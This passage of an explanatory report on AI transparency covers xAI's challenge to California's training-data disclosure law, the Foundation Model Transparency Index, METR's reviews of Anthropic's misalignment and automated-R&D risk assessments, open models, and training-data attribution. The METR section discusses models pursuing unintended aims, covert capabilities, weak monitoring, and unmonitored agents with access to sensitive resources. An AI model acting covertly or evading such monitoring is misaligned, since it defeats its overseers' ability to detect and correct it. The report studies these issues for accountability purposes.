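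The first is compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that California dictates what it must publish, based on the content of that speech, so courts should apply strict scrutiny. California would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. xAI also suspects the state of trying to influence Grok's answers by exposing data it considers biased. California replies that the summaries are facts about a product, so a more lenient test applies. LawAI, a legal think tank, finds parts of xAI's argument weak because the exemptions for security and defence depend on a system's purpose, which has little to do with anyone's viewpoint, and developers don't have to report on bias.

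xAI's second argument is that the law is vague. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and it introduces its list of twelve topics with "including, but not limited to". According to xAI, a developer can't know how much detail is enough and has to disclose too much to be safe.

xAI's third and most ambitious argument is that the law takes its trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, that trade secrets can be property. xAI says that a model's quality depends on its data and that it spends heavily to find sources its rivals don't use. It argues that publishing those sources would make the secret worthless, and that California would pay nothing for it. In an example from the complaint, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, xAI says OpenAI would almost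 certainly acquire an important dataset if it learned that xAI used it.

xAI presents this claim in two versions, which Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, examines in turn. In the stronger version, the law is an outright appropriation, as if the state had seized land for a road. Hattingh knows of no trade secret owner who has won on that theory. xAI would have to show that the summary itself gives away the secret, and a clue to the secret wouldn't be enough. But a company can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how.

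The more conventional version of the takings claim is that the law burdens xAI's property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret. xAI says it had been operating for a full year before it learned of the planned rules. Hattingh answers that California already requires companies to disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that no tradition protects high-level summaries of AI training data. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which companies are free to refuse. Hattingh concedes that this argument is weaker for older models, because a developer can't withdraw a release it made in 2022.

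California adds that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. This is harder for xAI to answer because its own statement was general and presumably revealed nothing valuable. If California accepts such statements, xAI loses no secrets. Its trade secret claim therefore depends on the fear that the state will demand more, and so on its argument that the law is vague.

### The refusal and the appeal

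Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from the order. Bernal thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, because customers can use the information to choose between models, for example by checking whether a model's training included certain medical data.

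That left two possible tests. Under the more lenient one, a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome, but the Supreme Court has mostly used it for misleading advertising. Bernal chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. On vagueness, he noted that the list of topics was precise and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

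This endorsement of the law was weaker than the headlines suggested. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued in May that satisfying "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had asserted and that this wasn't enough. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it also accused Bernal of speculating that the state might someday prove a better one. California replied in July that helping consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation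 at Columbia University, supported the state. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued for a relaxed test for any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. It's a good question, because almost any fact about a product will interest some customer. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Until it does, the law stays in force and the case before Bernal is on hold. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling could threaten other disclosure laws.

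California answers the trade secrets claim by emphasising how general the summaries can be, but the more general they are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone.

### Which disclosures would answer which questions

Shen and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, approach the same problem from the other end. They start from what people want to find out and work back to the information they would need. They sort disclosure into two levels, description of the data and access to it, with five steps in all. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book:

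| Step | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, kinds of source, processing, whether any of it is under copyright | The model trained on books, some of them under copyright |
| 1b. Supply chain information | When, how and from whom the data came; licences and vendors | Whether her publisher was a supplier |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for any document she submits | Whether her book is in the data |
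| 2b. Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Whether her book is in the released part |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | She can search for the book herself |

Step 2a is the first step that answers her question, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. AB 2013 requires only a description of the training data. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's aims and its required disclosures the specification gap. Developers would resist closing it. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

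Even a yes or no answer about whether a novel was in the training data can mislead. A search for exact phrases would miss a paraphrase or translation of the novel, and would also match a passage quoted in a review. The novelist can't find out by questioning the chatbot either, because a model may not recite a book it was trained on, and researchers have shown that models can complete passages word for word that weren't in their training data. To check a "no", somebody has to look at the data itself, which at least one US court has allowed copyright holders to do in a lawsuit.

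The gap is wider for bias. An auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs all of it or a large random sample. Even then, the data alone wouldn't show whether the model is fair. Developers can offset a skewed dataset by giving more weight to under-represented groups during training, and a model trained on representative data can still be unfair.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what they accurately disclose. Shen and colleagues argue that US food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, are a poor one. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading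 labels. AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in cereal but nobody can verify most of the twelve topics by examining the finished model.

The penalties make this worse. A developer that admits to using pirated books risks a copyright suit, while one that stays vague risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation. It would take 600,000 violations to match Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The EU's much higher maximum fine gives developers somewhat more reason to disclose, but OpenAI has so far avoided naming websites there too.

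The impact gap remains even if disclosures are complete and true. Consumers may not understand them, just as borrowers struggle with the 50 disclosure forms for a US federal home loan. Consumers may also have no alternative, because nearly all developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. And companies may change their disclosures instead of their products. After sesame labelling became compulsory in the United States, more products listed sesame, since over-reporting carries little risk. Similarly, a developer can safely say that its data "may be protected by copyright" whatever the data contains.

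### The case for a modest law

Orr objects that the EU summaries list the contents of training data without revealing why a developer chose them. This objection applies only partly to California's law, because two of its twelve topics are how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them. OpenAI answers that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world" and that processing improves performance. Nobody could use these answers to contest a decision. Orr borrows the phrase "transparency theater" for such statements.

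In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which Shen and colleagues cite, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more generally that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold anyone accountable for it; someone must also have the power to act on what they see. Even with a perfect summary, the illustrator would lack that power unless copyright law gave her a claim. That depends largely on whether training counts as fair use, which American courts are still debating.

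These objections are strongest against the idea that individuals will protect themselves by reading the summaries. The better argument for AB 2013 is that specialists can use them. Hattingh points out that collection dates show where a model's knowledge may be out of date. Information about sources can help researchers judge whether someone could have planted harmful material in the data, or whether test questions leaked into it and inflated the model's scores. Some uses will emerge only later, just as an ingredient list becomes more useful when scientists discover that one of the ingredients is toxic. Shen and colleagues likewise want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret the material for everyone else.

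Supporters also compare the law to food and drug labelling, which companies fought for years as an overreach or an attack on trade secrets, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. That history is a reason to discount xAI's alarm, but it doesn't show that this disclosure is useful. A stronger argument is that a competitor or the attorney general can sue a developer over a false published statement, though this only works if the statement is definite enough to be false. Developers could give definite answers on several of the twelve topics with little risk to trade secrets, including the months in which they collected their data and a plain "yes" on copyright.

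## Two outside assessments of what AI companies disclose

People who have only a developer's statement usually can't tell whether a definite claim is wrong or a true one leaves out what matters most. A team of university researchers tries to help them by scoring what companies publish against a fixed list of questions. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has instead read confidential material from Anthropic and published its opinion of the company's safety claims.

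### A hundred questions per company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers of foundation models, roughly the systems that EU law calls general-purpose AI models. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released the latest edition in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each.

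Each indicator is a question about the company's practices, with notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The researchers drew the questions from the literature on AI transparency, recent changes in the industry and their experience with earlier editions, then asked an advisory board and other AI researchers to review them. There are 34 questions about the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about how people use it and what effects that has.

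The "Crawling" indicator, for example, requires a developer to disclose its crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra would probably earn this point even though it lists no crawled websites, because the indicator doesn't require them.

"Train-test overlap" is much harder to satisfy. It requires the developer to measure and disclose how much of the training data also appears in the tests of the model's capabilities, because such overlap can inflate the model's scores. None of the 13 companies disclosed enough about this.

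The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report answering the questions. Seven agreed: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for six other companies from public material. They used AI agents to look for documents they had missed, and reviewed the results by hand. After scoring, they discussed the results with the companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise.

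### From 95 points to 14

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven reports from companies, six from the team |

The 2025 average score is 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Few companies scored near the average. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and was the only company to disclose information on six of the indicators. xAI, which is suing to block California's training data law, tied for last with the image generator Midjourney at 14.

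The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do so earned on average about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources used to build their models. This is probably because corporate customers, unlike ChatGPT users, can ask for documentation before signing a contract.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one. This is plausible, though five companies are too few to test it.

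Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released theirs and averaged only 30.

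Companies disclosed more about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often published too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. A customer who reads that a model passed a safety test may therefore be unable to find out how hard the test was.

### How much of the decline is real

The average score fell by 17 points in a year and a half, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Most of the fall comes from a change in the companies assessed. Four companies were new to the Index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) and averaged 21.5, while the 2024 leader, which had scored 85, was no longer in the sample. The nine companies scored in both years fell by six points, from an average of about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025.

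Even those six points are hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, the team merged some, added others on topics such as synthetic data, and made several stricter so that an answer had to be useful. As a result, a company could have lost points even if it published the same information in both years.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic both wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell 37 points and Anthropic's only 5, so declining to take part doesn't explain all of Mistral's drop.

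Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used to train its model (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours), but in 2025 it didn't, and no change in the wording of the questions explains that. Meta's loss of 29 points and OpenAI's of 14 also look too large to come only from stricter questions, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google answered the same questions and lost 6 points or fewer. IBM and Writer improved significantly. I read the results as evidence of a sharp decline at a few prominent companies, and as much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

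The earlier rise from 37 to 58 should be discounted similarly. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers asked companies to report directly, and the companies published new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators each. This benefited the public, but some of the points were easy to earn. Several companies, for instance, only had to clarify that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

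There appears to be no 2026 edition of the Index yet. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal publication of the same study. The scores are therefore old by the industry's standards. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the team assessed OpenAI for o3, Anthropic for Claude 4 and xAI for Grok 3. All three models have successors. The team also finished before California's training data law took effect and before the EU could enforce its own, so the Index can't yet show whether either law made companies more open.

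The researchers mostly can't check whether an answer is true, and the grades for the EU's training data summaries have the same limitation. A developer that misreported its energy use would probably keep the point. Somebody would need to see the company's records to find the error.

### What METR read at Anthropic

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. The report assesses risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its first report.

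Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it had.

METR's reviewers based Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the report, which includes passages omitted from the public version. They call the review, which appeared on 20 October, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none altered a conclusion.

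The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

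METR's agreement with the rating supports Anthropic less than it first appears to. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough harm, the argument weakens with each more capable model. Evidence that the risk was low because the safeguards worked would carry over better to the next model. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with the rating would miss this difference.

Examples in the withheld passages also led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Somebody who read all 186 public pages carefully would therefore still have come away with too favourable an impression, and could not have corrected it from the public text.

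Anthropic may have cut the examples for a legitimate reason rather than because they were unflattering, since descriptions of how monitoring fails could help somebody evade it. The public version also contains plenty that a company might prefer to hide. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several of these admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and credits Anthropic for its openness. His praise depends on the presumption that the company left out nothing worse. Outside readers can't check this, whereas METR could compare the two versions.

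METR's access was also limited. Its reviewers could compare the public version with the internal one to check whether it was complete, but they couldn't check the internal version against the company's data. If Anthropic's staff had made an honest mistake in both versions, METR could have spotted it only if the text contradicted itself or didn't make sense. Staff do make such mistakes. The post on ai.rud.is points out that the August report revealed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier.

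### More access, more redactions

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outside evaluators to see the information and share their evidence and conclusions. The October reviewers had started work under the old terms and didn't benefit from the change.

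The new arrangement produced two publications on 5 November, both about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone is ready for them. METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to the private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

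The two versions of the report are publicly known to differ in how certain Anthropic was about its speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the less certain wording of the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

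The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would assume the figure was well below 2, not that the company found it plausible that it had already passed 2. An Index researcher would have had no reason to deduct a point for this sentence, because the problem only became visible when somebody compared it with the private estimate.

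The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the disadvantage of this approach. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to trust METR's interpretation without seeing that evidence.

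### Counting disclosures and checking them

| | Transparency Index | METR in October | METR in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 13 companies | One section of one company's report | AI's effect on research speed at one company |
| Material | Public documents and companies' answers | The internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other data |
| The company's influence | Can decline to submit a report; can respond to scores | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Could redact, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
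| What readers can check | Whether the company published the information | METR's reasoning, but not the withheld passages | METR's conclusions and its descriptions of missing evidence |

The Index is better for comparing companies because they all answer the same questions and readers can check the disclosure behind each score. METR's method suits the questions that matter most for safety, where the decisive evidence is often confidential. But METR's conclusions about Anthropic do not show whether Google or xAI withholds more. A company that gives no outside reviewer access will never receive a critical review of this kind, so it is unfair to treat the criticism of Anthropic as a sign that its disclosures are worse than its competitors'.

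Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that an evaluator should publish as much of its evidence as possible, not only a verdict. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She gives three reasons. Companies could learn safety practices from one another, since public documents are the main way competitors hear about each other's work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

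The last reason seems the strongest to me, because the companies choose who gets access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. METR also relies on these for its research, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It has still repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, which is reassuring. The Index team has had a possible conflict of interest too. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, began a role at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

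Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right word for much of this work, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. If a company rates a risk as "low" without saying what probability that means, METR can criticise the argument but can't show the rating to be false. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's first report, from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report in response to the exchange, so a reviewer can sometimes improve a disclosure as well as judge it.

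### What California and New York require

Anthropic chose to invite METR, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires part of the underlying disclosure. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days.

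New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators have since amended it to closely follow California's publication requirements, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither law requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators in their risk assessments, but a developer can report that it involved none. California legislators considered requiring annual audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

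SB 53 also allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general can examine the full text if a dispute arises. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that it differs from the public version in an important way. In Anthropic's case, the public learned of such differences because the company had let METR read both versions.

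## Models whose training data, code and weights are all published

The developers of Olmo and Apertus, two families of language models, publish nearly everything that went into them, so anyone can examine the models without the developer's permission, which METR needed at Anthropic. Olmo, earlier written OLMo, is made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Apertus is made by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its training data summary has one of the highest grades for usefulness under the EU template.

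Researchers call such models fully open. Many better-known models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, are only open-weight: anyone can download the weights, but not the data and code used to train them. The table draws on the developers' own reports, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

| | Olmo 3 | Apertus (first version) | Typical open-weight model |
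|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion | Yes, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion | Yes |
| Training data | The mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and the pool of 9 trillion behind it | Names of the public datasets, and code that rebuilds the mix of 15 trillion tokens | Often little beyond the number of tokens |
| Code | For preparing data, training and testing | For preparing data, training and testing | Not necessarily |
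| Intermediate versions | Yes, from every stage | Yes | Usually not |
| Training logs | Yes | Not in the report's list of released materials | Usually not |

The Swiss team mostly publishes instructions for rebuilding its training data instead of the data itself. A reader has to download the public datasets and run the team's filters on them.

A company with only a model's weights can run the model on its own computers and adapt it. But if the model repeats a false claim, the company can't check whether the claim was in the training data. James Landay, the Denning Director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that open weights are "open distribution", not "an open model".

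### What outsiders have checked

None of the companies in the Transparency Index disclosed enough about the overlap between training data and tests, but outsiders can measure it for Olmo 3. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used its data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can exaggerate a model's progress, according to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). Another group used Olmo to study whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Ai2 chose these examples to promote its own approach, but the first study would not have been possible with weights alone.

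Researchers use the intermediate versions to study how models change during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares about 20 saved versions of each of several models, including Olmo, to find the order in which skills appear. The neuroscience study *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) relies mainly on OLMo 2 because its researchers knew of no better model of that size with enough saved versions.

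Replicating the whole training run is possible but expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the time for the 32-billion-weight model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. This excludes the research that produced the recipe. Most universities can't afford it, though they can repeat a single stage from a saved version or work with smaller models. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) reports that Ai2 released five such models on 30 November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

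Publishing training data doesn't correct its flaws. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. The cause still has to be found, though researchers are better placed to look for it than they would be with ChatGPT.

### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Ai2 also has a tool for examining individual answers. When a user chats with an Olmo model on Ai2's website, OLMoTrace can highlight the parts of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and show the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

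1. The software finds every passage of the answer that occurs somewhere in the training data. A passage can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word. The software drops any passage that is part of a longer match.
2. It looks up how common each token in a passage is and multiplies these frequencies together. Long passages and rare words give small products. The software keeps the passages with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
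3. For each remaining passage it fetches up to ten documents. If more than ten contain the passage, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and also merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives a document a higher score the more words it shares with the query, especially rare ones. The query here is the user's question together with the whole answer. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents.

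For the first step, the computer uses an index that Ai2 prepared, because reading all the training data for every answer would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that begins there. To look up a phrase, the computer goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and repeats this with the remaining half. About 40 such checks are enough. If the full phrase isn't in the list, the longest partial match is right next to where it would have been.

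For one OLMo 2 model, the index covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations. These steps took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens. The software would keep 23 passages from an answer of that length.

The ranking works less well than the search. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the documents for relevance, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. GPT-4o judged the top document relevant in 63% of conversations. In the others, the top document shared a passage with the answer but was too general or about something else.

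### Why a match doesn't show the cause

OLMoTrace is a good way to check a fact. In one of the paper's examples, an Olmo model writes, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace highlights these words and lists documents that contain them. The user can open one, read the surrounding text, follow the link to the original web page and decide whether to believe it.

OLMoTrace searches for the text of the answer and doesn't use the model's weights. It would find the same matches if a person or a different company's model had written the sentence, so a match can't show what happened inside Olmo, including whether it got the sentence from that page.

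Even if one of the pages did contribute, the user couldn't tell which. The model might have produced the same sentence if any one of them had been missing from its training data. It could also have learned the date from pages that word it differently, which an exact search misses. Some matches are just common phrasing. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one match for an answer about the singer Celine Dion is "performing at a young age and gained", which would fit almost any singer's biography.

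The absence of a match doesn't prove much either. If a model copies code but renames the variables, the exact match breaks into short fragments that many documents share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace trailed another method by about 30 to 45 points at ranking the true source of such code, except for very short snippets.

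Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its *Olmo 3* announcement. This is fair if it means anyone can search the data for the words of an answer, but many readers will take it to mean that Ai2 can identify where an answer came from. Liu and colleagues are more careful, and warn that users shouldn't treat the documents found by such a search as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

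### How the answer would change without a document

The goal of training data attribution is to measure a document's causal effect on an output, meaning how the output would change if the document had not been in the training data. The obvious method is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the outputs. At $2.75 million per training run, testing a thousand documents one at a time would cost $2.75 billion, and Olmo's training data has billions of documents.

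Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They use the slopes that training calculates, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Together these slopes form a list called a gradient. The method compares the gradient for the document with the gradient for the answer:

score = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

In a model with only two weights, and leaving out H for now, the gradient for a web page about the Space Needle might be (2, −1), so lowering the first weight or raising the second would reduce the error on that page. The gradient for the answer might be (3, 1), so lowering either weight would make the answer more likely. The score is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. It is positive because the gradients have the same sign for the first weight, which contributes more to the score than the second. Training on the page therefore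 made the answer more likely, and without the page the model should be somewhat less likely to give it.

H, the Hessian, accounts for the rest of the training data. It describes how sharply the loss on that data rises with each change to the weights. If the loss rises only slightly, one document can have a larger effect, so H⁻¹ raises the score.

H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to calculate with. Researchers therefore use approximations, and the crudest leaves H out, as in the example. Even then, they need a gradient for every document they score. Liu and colleagues chose to match text instead because they considered influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens.

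The theory also has problems. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula assumes training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop earlier. The result of real retraining also depends partly on chance. Removing documents one by one can also miss their combined effect. If fifty pages give the date of the Space Needle, the model may not need any one of them, so each could get a low score even though the model learned the date from them.

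### Recent tests of accuracy

To test whether influence functions identify the right documents, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by training small models twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have been responsible. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences that influence functions scored highest came from the removed set.

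The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while BM25, which only compares words, got 100%. For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of training data and 26% with Wikipedia. Getting these figures also required a wrong version of each sentence for comparison, which someone investigating an ordinary chatbot answer might not have.

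Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the question. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of one method's top sentences mentioned only one of the two places. Some of these probably helped the model, so the low percentages for facts partly reflect how models learn. Removing sentences didn't reliably remove facts, either. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts its data supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 60% of them right. There may be no short list of documents responsible for those facts.

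Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods on invented facts that a model could only have learned from the documents stating them. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Decoy documents that resembled the question but concerned something else reduced TRAK's success to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

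Yu and colleagues also found why the methods failed and how to improve them. The evidence in a document is usually in a few tokens, but standard methods average over all of them. The usual measure of error also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. When the model gives the right token a probability of 99%, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under the measure the researchers prefer. When they changed the measure and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Changing the measure alone also improved results on a separate test with real facts.

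Methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data may quickly become more accurate, at least for facts that a few documents state plainly. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in training data, removed the ten examples with the highest influence scores for each fact, and retrained the model, which then repeated the false facts less often. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports recent findings that language models' influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove the data or change its weight.

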